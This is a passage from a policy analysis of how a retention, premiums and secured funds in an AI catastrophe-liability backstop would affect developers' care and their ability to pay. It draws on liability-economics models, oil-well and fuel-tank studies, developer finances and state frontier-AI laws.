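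Supporters of industry-first payment reasonably answer that the government can help victims and still make developers pay. A law could turn every dollar of federal relief into a debt that the industry must repay. The government would then need a credible plan to collect the debt instead of a credible threat to withhold relief. Five surviving developers could repay $17 billion over ten years if each paid $340 million a year, before interest.

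Congress might still cancel the debt if it thought repayment would weaken an industry vital to national security. A debt of several trillion dollars would be uncollectable under any law. Trout notes that even governments would be unable to pay damages for an existential catastrophe.

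## Whether a larger retention makes developers more careful

All four ways of setting the amounts assume to some degree that a developer with more of its own money at risk will take more care. Economists have a standard model for testing that idea, much of it from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) deals separately with insurers that can observe how careful their customers are and insurers that cannot. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) adds people and firms too poor to pay for all the harm they might do. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines whether the law should make such parties hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance.

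### How much care a stake buys

Suppose a developer spends *x* dollars a year on care, such as testing, security and monitoring. The chance of an accident in that year is *p*(*x*). It falls as *x* rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes a loss *L*. The developer pays the smallest of three amounts: the loss *L*, its retention *R* and its assets *A*. Call that amount its stake, *S*. A developer that wants to keep its costs down chooses *x* to minimize

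*x* + *p*(*x*) × *S*.

It keeps spending until the last dollar of care lowers its expected payment by exactly one dollar:

−*p*′(*x*) × *S* = 1,

where −*p*′(*x*) is the drop in probability that one more dollar buys. Society bears the whole loss, so the best level of care for society satisfies the same equation with *L* in place of *S*. If the retention or the assets are smaller than the loss, the developer stops too early. With a $5 billion stake in a $100 billion loss, the dollar at which it stops caring would still have saved society $20.

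In Shavell's papers, only the injurer's assets limit what it pays. A retention that caps what a developer owes has the same effect, because it makes no difference to the developer whether the law or its own assets set the most it can be made to pay.

As a hypothetical example, let the yearly chance of an accident be

*p*(*x*) = 2% × *e*^(−*x* / $100 million),

and let every accident cost $100 billion. Each $100 million of care then removes about 63% of the remaining risk. Solving the equation gives *x* = $100 million × ln(*S* / $5 billion) for any stake above $5 billion, and no care for any stake up to that amount.

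| Stake | Yearly spending on care | Yearly chance of an accident | Care plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0 | 2% | $2 billion |
| $5 billion | $0 | 2% | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $139 million | 0.5% | $639 million |
| $50 billion | $230 million | 0.2% | $430 million |
| $100 billion | $300 million | 0.1% | $400 million |

Raising the retention from $0.5 billion to $5 billion multiplies the developer's bill by ten but prevents no additional harm. Raising it from $5 billion to $20 billion saves society almost $1.4 billion a year, and going from $20 billion to $100 billion saves only about $240 million more. So a retention far below the size of the catastrophe can produce most of the savings, but one that is too small may produce none.

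The $5 billion threshold comes from the invented numbers. If care cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be $0.5 billion, and a developer with $5 billion at stake would spend $23 million on care and cut the risk to 0.2%. Shavell's 1986 paper finds the same pattern, with no care below some level of assets and rising care above it. His 2005 paper instead assumes that the first dollars spent on care are extremely effective, so even a tiny stake leads to a little care. Developers can presumably take some cheap precautions, so a small retention might lead them to take those and not much else.

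Most developers have something to lose besides the retention. If a catastrophe would cost a developer $20 billion in future profits, whatever the law made it pay, the developer would spend $139 million on care even with no retention. Adding a $0.5 billion retention would lead it to spend about $2.5 million more, which would lower the yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.49%.

A backstop can also make developers less careful than they are now. Under ordinary liability, a developer with $20 billion in assets has all of it at stake. If Congress created a backstop that capped the developer's liability at $0.5 billion, its spending on care in the example would fall from $139 million to zero and the risk would quadruple. No retention gives a developer a larger stake than full liability already does, unless the developer expects a bailout. A backstop that left the developer's debt in place would avoid this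 problem.

A developer's stake affects whether it releases a model as well as how much care it takes. In the example, a developer with a $5 billion stake takes no care and expects to pay $100 million a year, while society expects to lose $2 billion. If the model would bring $500 million a year in benefits, all kept by the developer, it would release the model at a large expected cost to everyone else. With a $100 billion stake, its expected cost would be $400 million a year, the same as society's. It would still release the model, and this would be the right decision because the benefits would exceed the cost to society.

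The analysis so far assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the care the law requires owes nothing, so it has more to gain from reaching that standard. If courts required the ideal $300 million of care in the example, a stake of about $37 billion would be enough to make the developer comply, compared with $100 billion under strict liability. Shavell derives this advantage in general form. It depends on courts knowing how much care is enough, which is hard when developers themselves disagree.

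### Making a catastrophe smaller

A developer can also reduce the damage from an accident, for instance by limiting how many systems a model can reach or by preparing to shut it down quickly. If every catastrophe would cost more than the developer's retention, the retention gives it no reason to do so. Suppose a developer has a $20 billion retention and a 0.5% yearly chance of an accident, and a shutdown system would reduce the loss from $100 billion to $50 billion. The system would reduce society's expected losses by $250 million a year, but the developer would save nothing because it would pay $20 billion for an accident with or without the system.

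The developer might even prefer a change that makes a disaster less likely but larger. Lowering the chance from 0.5% to 0.4% while doubling the loss to $200 billion would reduce the developer's expected payment from $100 million to $80 million, but raise society's expected loss from $500 million to $800 million.

In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) adapted Shavell's 2005 model to people who control how much harm an accident does rather than how likely it is. They found that the best policy could be to ban people from the activity if they cannot pay. Trout reads the two papers as suggesting that a minimum asset requirement may work better when the injurer controls the probability of an accident, and compulsory insurance when the injurer controls the size of the loss. AI developers control both, so neither result settles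 the question for them.

Congress could restore some of the missing incentive by making the developer pay a share of losses above its retention, as TRIA makes insurers pay 20%. If the developer with the shutdown system owed 10% of losses between $20 billion and $100 billion, the system would save it $25 million a year, enough to justify a fairly expensive system. But the developer would need another $8 billion to pay its share of a $100 billion loss.

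### Premiums that follow the risk

A premium can give a developer the same incentive as a retention without waiting for an accident. Suppose an insurer, a mutual or the government covers everything above the retention and charges exactly the expected cost, *p*(*x*) × (*L* − *R*), and suppose it can see how much care the developer takes. The developer's total cost is then

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *R* + *p*(*x*) × (*L* − *R*) = *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

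The developer bears the full expected loss and spends the ideal $300 million on care whether the retention is zero or $20 billion. With no retention, it would pay a premium of $100 million a year, while a $20 billion retention would reduce the premium to $80 million but leave the developer to cover losses averaging $20 million a year.

The law has to require developers to carry this insurance. In the example, a developer with $5 billion in assets and no insurance faces an expected cost of $100 million a year. Full insurance would raise that to $400 million, including the premium and the cost of the care that keeps it low. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral firm in this position will not buy insurance voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

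Real premiums will follow the risk only roughly. Suppose the premium falls by *q* dollars for each dollar that care takes off the expected loss above the retention. The developer then behaves as if its stake were *R* + *q* × (*L* − *R*). In the example, the yearly chance of an accident depends on *R* and *q* as follows.

| Retention | Flat premium (*q* = 0) | Premium that reflects a quarter of the change (*q* = 0.25) | Accurate premium (*q* = 1) |
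|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 2% | 0.39% | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 2% | 0.35% | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

A developer has more reason to be careful with a $0.5 billion retention and a premium that reflects only a quarter of the effect of its safety on expected losses than with a $20 billion retention and a flat premium. The size of the retention matters most in the first column, where the premium does not depend on the developer's safety.

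Existing federal programs charge for cover in ways that give the insured little reason to be careful. TRIA charges nothing in advance, and Trout observes that the nuclear indemnity fee could have influenced only the operator's choice of maximum output at the design stage. An AI backstop priced like either one would need a large retention to keep developers careful.

Insurance with a flat premium can make a firm less careful than no insurance would. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $200 million in assets that must buy a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may cut back on training, because the policy protects the $200 million it would otherwise stand to lose in an accident.

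Insurance can make a party less careful even if an accident would still take everything it has, because the premium leaves it with less to lose. In one of Shavell's 2005 examples, someone with $50 in assets could cause $100 of harm. Spending $2.49 on care would lower the chance from 15% to 10%. With $50 at stake, this is just worthwhile, because it saves the person $2.50 on average. If the law requires assets and cover totaling about $87, the premium reduces the stake to about $46. Care then saves only $2.32 on average, less than it costs, so the person stops taking it. In the AI example the effect would be slight, because a developer with $20 billion would pay a flat premium of about $0.4 billion to insure the remaining $80 billion.

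Shavell therefore considers a minimum asset requirement as an alternative when insurers cannot observe care. The requirement keeps out the firms with the least to lose and does not weaken the incentives of those that remain. But it also excludes some firms whose work would be worth the risk, so the best requirement in his model is always less than the full harm. Similarly, a retention that each developer must prove it can pay would keep the poorest laboratories out of the frontier market without making the richest ones any safer.

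### Bonds for Texas oil wells

The best field evidence on firms that cannot pay for the damage they cause comes from oil and gas. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee to cover environmental damage. Before that, a small driller could cause more damage than it could pay for and leave the rest unpaid by going bankrupt. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records to measure what changed.

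Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule would first apply to them. This let Boomhower compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of firms that did not yet need them. For departures and environmental damage, he looked for abrupt shifts in the Texas figures around the time of the rule change and checked the results against Louisiana, where the rules had not changed in this way.

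| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of firms leaving the industry during the year of the change | Up about 5 to 7 percentage points, from roughly 10% |
| Wells that departing firms abandoned, per lease | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down about 24% |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

Boomhower reports in the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* that the effects were concentrated among small firms. Of the smallest fifth of firms, which earned less than about $27,000 a year, 28% left in the year of the change, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Departing firms abandoned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16. Output at the smaller four-fifths of firms fell by about 5%.

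This fits the model. Large drillers could already pay for the damage they might do, so the bond gave them no new reason to be careful, and their violations did not change. Small drillers now had to bear costs they had been able to escape. The other Texas rule changes that Boomhower lists from that time were mostly procedural, which makes a different explanation less likely. But the blowout figures cover the whole state, so they cannot show which firms improved.

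The study is weaker evidence for a larger retention than it first appears, because the law combined greater responsibility with screening and risk-based pricing, and the results do not separate the three. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), part of the improvement came about because the firms with the worst environmental records left and larger, more careful firms took over their production. Insurers also charged drillers according to their finances and safety records.

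Frontier developers are much richer than these drillers, but they are in the small driller's position when a loss exceeds their assets. The Texas results suggest that making developers answerable for more of such a loss would affect how careful they are. The results are much weaker evidence on whether anyone would sell a large enough guarantee, or what would happen if the least careful developer left the market. Texas had thousands of producers to take over the wells, whereas a departing AI developer's models and staff might go to a rival that was no more careful.

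Responsibility can also push risky assets toward firms with less to lose. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue US oil and gas wells often pass to smaller firms. Transferred wells keep producing similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged, which leaves an environmental risk. A larger retention would likewise give an AI developer more reason to hold dangerous models in a thinly funded company, so a statute would have to specify when the original developer remained responsible.

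### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Petrol stations provide evidence on pricing. In the late 1980s, federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. In response, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to pay for cleanups. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and petrol taxes covered most of the cost. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and the state closed it to new claims. From July 1995, tank owners there had to buy private insurance, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

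*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the switch, the share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs.

Private insurers gave owners a reason to replace bad tanks. One insurer charged between $185 and $1,850 a year per tank, depending on its age and construction. A double-walled tank that would not corrode cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one, but it saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. Owners using the public funds paid the same fee with either tank.

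The comparison avoids some common problems. Nearly all owners used the public fund where it existed because it was so cheap, so careful owners were not choosing private insurance and leaving careless ones in the fund. Michigan also had slightly older tanks and had expected more leaks than its neighbors. Owners who hid leaks to protect their premiums faced fines of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank.

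Yin and colleagues tested a change in pricing rather than a larger retention. The private policies had deductibles as low as $5,000, about 4% of the average cleanup cost. Owners became more careful even though insurers still paid most of the cost, as the model predicts when premiums depend on risk. This finding is a reason not to charge a flat fee for a public AI layer.

*Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, which also studies fuel tanks, explains why insurance may work better than fines or safety rules. It finds that fines after a leak lose their deterrent effect when small firms go bankrupt, and that firms ignore safety rules when regulators lack the resources to check everyone.

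The fuel-tank result depends on conditions that AI does not yet meet. A tank's age and material predicted leaks well, and an insurer could ask about both. Insurers also had plenty of claims to learn from, since the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that there were 6,300 new leaks a year. Nobody knows with similar confidence which features of an AI system predict a $100 billion accident. Premiums might still reward precautions that experts consider useful, such as strong security, but a developer could satisfy an insurer's checklist without becoming much safer. In the model, that means a low *q* and a stronger case for a substantial retention.

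### Racing and overconfidence

The model assumes that a developer knows its own risks and weighs future losses rationally. Trout argues in a December 2025 article that lack of assets is only one of several things that distort care in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, which they may see as necessary for survival. The industry is young, and Trout expects many of its venture-backed companies to be overconfident. Safety research also costs a lot up front, and competitors can benefit from the results. The model can show how the race for market share and overconfidence would change the effect of a retention.

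An overconfident developer acts as if its stake were smaller. Suppose it thinks an accident is ten times less likely than it really is, at every level of care. A $100 billion stake then affects it as a $10 billion stake would affect a developer with accurate beliefs. It spends $69 million on care, and the true risk is 1% a year. With a $20 billion retention, it would spend nothing on care. In this example, underestimating the risk of a $100 billion loss tenfold weakens the incentive to take care more than judging the risk correctly but having only $20 billion to pay.

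A larger retention makes an overconfident developer less careful if it replaces cover that someone else has priced well, because the premium is based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. If the insurer covers the whole loss, the developer's premium falls as it spends more on safety, so it spends the ideal $300 million however confident it is. With a $20 billion retention, it relies partly on its own optimistic estimate, spends $280 million and leaves a risk of 0.12%. With a $100 billion retention and no insurance, the risk is 1%.

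The choice between a retention and a premium therefore depends partly on who judges the risk better. Developers have inside knowledge, which favors a retention, but they also tend to believe what suits them, which favors a premium set by someone else. If the insurer shares the industry's optimism, its premiums will be too low to correct for that bias.

Racing makes care more expensive for a developer, because care takes time and a delayed release may lose customers to a rival. Suppose each dollar the developer spends on care also costs it $4 in lost business. Most of that business goes to competitors, so society loses much less than the developer does. A $100 billion stake would then lead the developer to spend only $139 million on care, the same amount as a $20 billion stake without a race. A $20 billion stake would have no effect, and neither would a $100 billion stake if the developer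 were also overconfident by a factor of ten.

These figures make Trout's concern plausible but do not show how large either distortion is at an actual developer. A fivefold cost from racing reduces a developer's stake by the same proportion as having only enough assets to pay a fifth of the loss. The two problems also compound, so evidence of racing strengthens the case for a larger retention but suggests that it would have less effect.

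Accurate premiums would not stop developers from racing, because a developer would still lose business whenever it slowed down. In the example, even a premium that fully reflected the risk would lead the developer to spend only $139 million on care. An insurer can do more by refusing cover to any developer that skips a required test. If one insurer or mutual covered all the leading developers, as Trout recommends, it could impose the same delay on each, and none would fall behind the others. A developer outside the arrangement, such as a foreign competitor, could still use the delay to catch up.

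## Whether a developer could pay its retention after a catastrophe

A $20 billion retention exposes a developer to a $20 billion loss only if the developer could pay that much after an accident. In 2025, Trout asked whether each leading developer could meet a sudden liability of this size.

Trout chose $20 billion as roughly the limit of commercial insurance for one company, not as an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost. The largest property and liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay up to a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several, and Trout estimates that one company's policies could total at most $20 billion. US property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, the capital they hold beyond what they expect to owe, so a single $20 billion claim would use almost 2% of it.

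### The $20 billion test, then and now

Trout thought it extremely unlikely that paying $20 billion would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Each had net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Most start-ups failed the test. Mistral, Cohere, Scale AI and Anthropic had yearly revenue of between $30 million and $2 billion, and most of their value was in algorithms, reputation and staff. A bankrupt company can't easily sell those, and its researchers could leave because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. Trout thought Anthropic might avoid this by raising more money. OpenAI might too, although it had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024 and its investors could have panicked. xAI looked safer because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and a supercomputer with about $4 billion of chips, if it owned them.

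Those finances date from mid-2025, and the start-ups have since raised enormous sums.

| Developer | Trout's answer in 2025 | Cash, or money raised in 2026 | Latest revenue figure | Latest market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Could pay | More cash than Anthropic in June | Hundreds of billions a year (2025) | Low trillions (2025) |
| Meta | Could pay | Less cash than Anthropic in June | Hundreds of billions a year (2025) | Low trillions (2025) |
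| Anthropic | Probably not, unless investors helped | $131 billion on hand, then an $81.3 billion share sale | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $1.5 trillion at listing |
| OpenAI | Uncertain | $122 billion raised | $13 billion projected for 2025 | $852 billion |
| xAI | Safer than the other start-ups | $75 billion raised by its owner, SpaceX | $0.1 billion a year (late 2024) | $2 trillion targeted by SpaceX |

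Anthropic's position has changed the most. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. At the end of June, only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash (Williams, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, 2026). The share sale in November raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed the company as the seller of 97% of the shares and existing owners as the sellers of the rest. If that split held, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, which would bring its cash to roughly $210 billion minus whatever it has spent since June.

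Anthropic now passes Trout's test on cash alone. It expects to pay $69.8 billion under its existing contracts in the year after September 30, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Even if its revenue stopped throughout that year, it could cover those contracts and a $20 billion liability and have about $120 billion left for wages and other costs.

OpenAI could probably pay its retention too, but this is less certain. AlgeriaTech reports that it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, but a funding round's total can include money that investors have promised but not yet paid, and OpenAI has been spending heavily. Whether xAI could pay now depends on its owner, SpaceX, which was targeting a valuation of $2 trillion before it went public in June, according to AlgeriaTech. A laboratory with the 2025 finances of Mistral or Cohere would still fall far short.

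Net assets are a poor measure of ability to pay for companies that raise money through notes whose value rises with their shares. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, while its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to such notes, which increased Anthropic's reported liabilities as investors valued the company more highly. A regulator who looked only at net assets would have concluded that the company was getting poorer. Cash is a better test of whether a developer could pay quickly, provided the cash would still be there after a catastrophe.

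### What existing insurance would pay

Private insurance would add little. In its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It warned that any single insurer, and possibly the entire industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that insurers might also lack the expertise, and that one incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

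Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely such a loss is. But it matches what insurers have told Trout about the limits of the market.

Anthropic also disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses with no upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). After a catastrophe, the companies holding these indemnities could claim the same cash that the developer needs for its retention.

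Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is the largest example of a frontier developer paying for harm. Sellers adds that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole sum. But Anthropic agreed to the settlement while its revenue was growing rapidly and investors were eager to fund it, so the settlement is weak evidence of whether a developer could pay thirteen times as much during a disaster.

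OpenAI's reported insurance of about $300 million would cover 1.5% of a $20 billion liability, and perhaps much less. Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely forms of an AI catastrophe. Policies also limit the payout for a single error. If a $300 million policy had a $50 million limit per error and one faulty model led to a thousand lawsuits, the insurer could treat them all as one claim and pay only $50 million.

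### Why market value is poor security

When Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, the sale price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News 2026, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*). Trading opened at $111.50, which briefly raised its value to more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). This gain of about $500 billion was 25 times the liability in Trout's test. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had been worth $183 billion less than a year earlier.

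A price that rises this fast can also collapse. A company can turn market value into cash only by selling shares or borrowing against its future profits. A catastrophe would make both harder just when the developer owed the most, because customers and lenders might leave.

Take a hypothetical developer worth $300 billion, with $15 billion in cash, no debt and a $20 billion retention. The other $285 billion of its value is what investors expect its business to earn in future. After an accident it must raise $5 billion. Investors who supply that money will want shares worth at least $5 billion once the developer has paid its retention. By then its cash is gone and the business is all that remains. If the business is worth *B* billion dollars after the accident, they need

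5 / *B*

of the company.

| Fall in the value of the business | What remains | Share of the company needed to raise $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $285 billion | 1.8% |
| 50% | $142.5 billion | 3.5% |
| 90% | $28.5 billion | 17.5% |
| 98% | $5.7 billion | 88% |
| 99% | $2.85 billion | No share is large enough |

The developer could in theory still pay its retention after losing 98% of its value, so Trout was right to take the ability to raise money seriously. But investors would have to judge within weeks of a disaster what the remaining business was worth, and many would refuse to invest at any price.

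The calculation also assumes that the developer owes exactly $20 billion. Suppose the accident caused $100 billion of damage and the backstop left the full debt in place. With $15 billion in cash and a business now worth $28.5 billion, the developer could not pay it all. If investors put in $5 billion, the money would go to creditors and the shares would still be worthless, so nobody would invest. Leaving the debt in place gives a developer more reason to be careful, but it can stop the developer from raising even enough to pay its retention. Congress could reduce this conflict by letting new investors recover their money before the government collects on its claim for losses above the retention.

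If the developer can't raise the $5 billion, victims may lose far more than that. In a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral take that collateral first, and the other creditors generally share what is left in proportion to what they are owed. Suppose the developer also owes $10 billion to the companies that supply its computing power. Claims then total $30 billion against $15 billion in cash, so victims receive half of their $20 billion and lose $10 billion instead of $5 billion. Delay would shrink the payout further, since a failing company that loses $4 billion a year would have only $3 billion left after three years of litigation.

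Actual developers have much larger commitments. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $213.8 billion of that is conditional or cancellable, AdValorem reports, which leaves roughly $680 billion. Suppliers could rent the unused capacity to others, so their claims in a bankruptcy would be smaller than the contract totals. But fewer customers would want that capacity if the same catastrophe had frightened them away from AI in general.

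These contracts also link the developers to one another. Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service alone. It also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, under an agreement that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic failed, the owners of two rival developers would lose one of their biggest customers just as they had to pay into an industry layer.

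### Ways to secure the payment

Congress could require developers to secure the retention in advance, as the NRC requires nuclear operators to do for the much smaller premiums they may owe. The main options differ in cost, in how likely the money is to be available after a catastrophe, and in who ultimately bears the loss.

| Method | Yearly cost of securing $20 billion | Would the money be there? | Who bears the loss |
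|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or Treasury bills in a trust | $1.6 billion | Yes, even if the developer is bankrupt | The developer |
| Letter of credit | $300 million, plus any collateral | Yes, if the bank is sound and cannot withdraw | The developer, or the bank if the developer fails |
| Parent guarantee | Very little | Only if the parent can still pay | The parent |
| Commercial insurance | $1.2 billion to $2 billion, if anyone would sell it | Yes, unless an exclusion applies | The insurer |
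| Captive | Up to $1.6 billion, depending on how much cash it holds | Only if it keeps its cash outside the group | The group that owns it |
| Catastrophe bond | Probably at least as much as insurance | Yes, if the event fits the bond's definition | Investors |

The cost of the trust is based on a 12% return expected by a developer's investors and a 4% yield on Treasury bills, and the cost of the letter of credit is based on a 1.5% fee. All three rates are hypothetical. The insurance figure uses the 6% to 10% that insurers mentioned to Trout for much smaller policies.

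Cash in a trust is the most dependable choice because the trustee would hold it for future victims and other creditors could not reach it. A $20 billion trust would take about a tenth of Anthropic's cash and cost it around 2% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. A small laboratory could not fund a trust that size.

With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay on demand and then recovers the money from the developer. The developer keeps its cash for other uses and still has the full retention at stake. Banks usually issue these letters for a year at a time, so a bank that lost confidence in a developer could decline to renew just before an accident. The law could prevent a gap in coverage by requiring the bank to pay the full sum into a trust if the developer failed to replace the letter before it expired. A financially weak developer would have to pledge collateral. Banks would also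 examine a developer's finances more closely than its safety testing.

Parent guarantees are cheap because nobody sets any money aside. They work well if the parent is rich and diversified, but not if it depends on the same AI business. Unrelated companies could also give guarantees, and some already do so for large sums. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a separate company that leases chips to Anthropic. But Broadcom is one of Anthropic's suppliers and had business to gain, and chips keep some value if a borrower defaults, whereas a company that guaranteed payment for a catastrophe would have nothing to seize afterward.

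Commercial insurance and catastrophe bonds protect victims, but they pass the loss to someone else, so they belong in the layers above the retention and do not secure the retention itself. Buyers of a catastrophe bond pay their money into a trust upfront, which keeps it safe if the developer goes bankrupt. Alphabet turned to such bonds for earthquake cover in 2020, according to a news report that Trout cites. Instruments can measure an earthquake within minutes, but a court might take years to decide whether a model caused a blackout. A bond that paid on the size of the damage alone would pay sooner, but investors would then also be insuring blackouts unrelated to AI.

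Security might not make the richest developers more careful. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is a guess about two people, but it is consistent with the evidence from Texas, where the bond requirement made no difference to violations by large drillers. Trout was surprised to conclude, contrary to his earlier work, that lack of assets was not the most important distortion in frontier AI. For a company that could pay anyway, security mainly protects victims.

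### Why Trout would bar captives

A captive can be cheaper than commercial insurance because it avoids the insurer's profit margin and some regulatory filings. A developer that uses one also shares less information with outsiders. Trout expects the largest AI companies to use pure captives to meet any insurance mandate if the law lets them.

He objects that nobody independent would then judge the risk. If a developer's managers were overconfident or determined to beat a rival, their own subsidiary would be unlikely to overrule them by raising the premium or refusing cover. It would also have little reason to pay for safety research that helped competitors. An ordinary insurer has to protect its financial strength rating because customers check it, but a captive has no other customers and could ignore a downgrade. Insurance regulators would still require the captive to hold a minimum amount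 of capital.

Captives could hurt smaller developers as well. If the biggest companies insured themselves, the rest might be too few to support a mutual or attract a specialist insurer. Trout would therefore accept only insurers with a high rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best.

He makes the same objection to letting developers hold a minimum amount of assets instead of buying insurance. A retention is also self-insurance, so his argument is a reason not to let the retention replace outside cover entirely. It does not rule out using a captive only to hold the retention. The law would need to ensure that the money exists, because a captive's $20 billion in assets might consist entirely of loans to a parent that had just gone bankrupt. The law could require the captive to hold Treasury bills with an independent custodian and forbid it to lend them back to its owner.

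### Escaping through a subsidiary

Trout's answers for the largest companies assume that victims could collect from the parent company, but shareholders, including parent companies, are not normally liable for a company's debts. Musk's fortune made xAI look better able to pay in 2025, but he would have had no general duty to use it to compensate xAI's victims. SpaceX has no such duty now either, unless it has promised to pay or a court makes an exception.

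A developer could use this protection deliberately. Suppose a parent with $100 billion in cash sets up a subsidiary with $100 million to train and release its models. The subsidiary rents chips from the parent, which owns the brand, signs the customers and collects the profits. A model then causes a $30 billion accident. If the law treats only the subsidiary as the developer, the subsidiary owes the $20 billion retention, pays $100 million and goes bankrupt. The parent keeps $99.9 billion. Because the group could lose only half a percent of the retention, it would take fewer precautions than if it had to pay the full amount.

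Courts sometimes make a parent company pay in such cases, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually require proof that the parent abused the separate company, and their rulings are hard to predict. Separate companies often have legitimate purposes. The one that owns Anthropic's leased chips is a way to borrow money, but people harmed by Anthropic could not claim those chips because a separate company owns them.

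A better rule would make every company under common control with the developer liable for the full retention. TRIA similarly treats affiliated insurers as one insurer.

The statute would have to define control carefully. Anthropic's founders own a company whose special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. A rule covering everyone with a majority of the votes could make that company liable for $20 billion. A rule limited to parent companies and subsidiaries with an economic interest would avoid this, but it would exclude outside investors who own a large minority of a developer and share in its profits.

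Group liability does not help if the group has already paid its money out to shareholders or sold the dangerous model. The law could let victims recover unusually large payouts made in the years before an accident. It could also keep the seller of a model liable until the buyer had posted the same security. Most directly, a regulator could refuse to let any company release a frontier model until someone had secured the full retention. A subsidiary with $100 million could not do that alone, so the parent would have to commit its own money before the release.

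## Revenue, market value or compute as the measure

A regulator that wants a retention secured before a release has to base each developer's figure on something it can measure. Lawmakers have already chosen measures for a different purpose, which is to define a frontier developer. Nearly all the definitions that California, New York and members of Congress have written since 2025 combine computing power with money.

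### The measures in existing laws

California legislated first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law tests both the model's training compute and the developer's revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally looked at compute and at whether that compute had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). An amendment then replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Making the two states' laws match is a good reason for the change, but it is little evidence that revenue is the better measure.

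Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which adds a new measure, the amount a company spends on developing AI.

| Law or bill | Compute test | Money test for the heaviest duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Signed in 2025 |
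| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | The same, with a $50 million minimum for any duties at all | Discussion draft |
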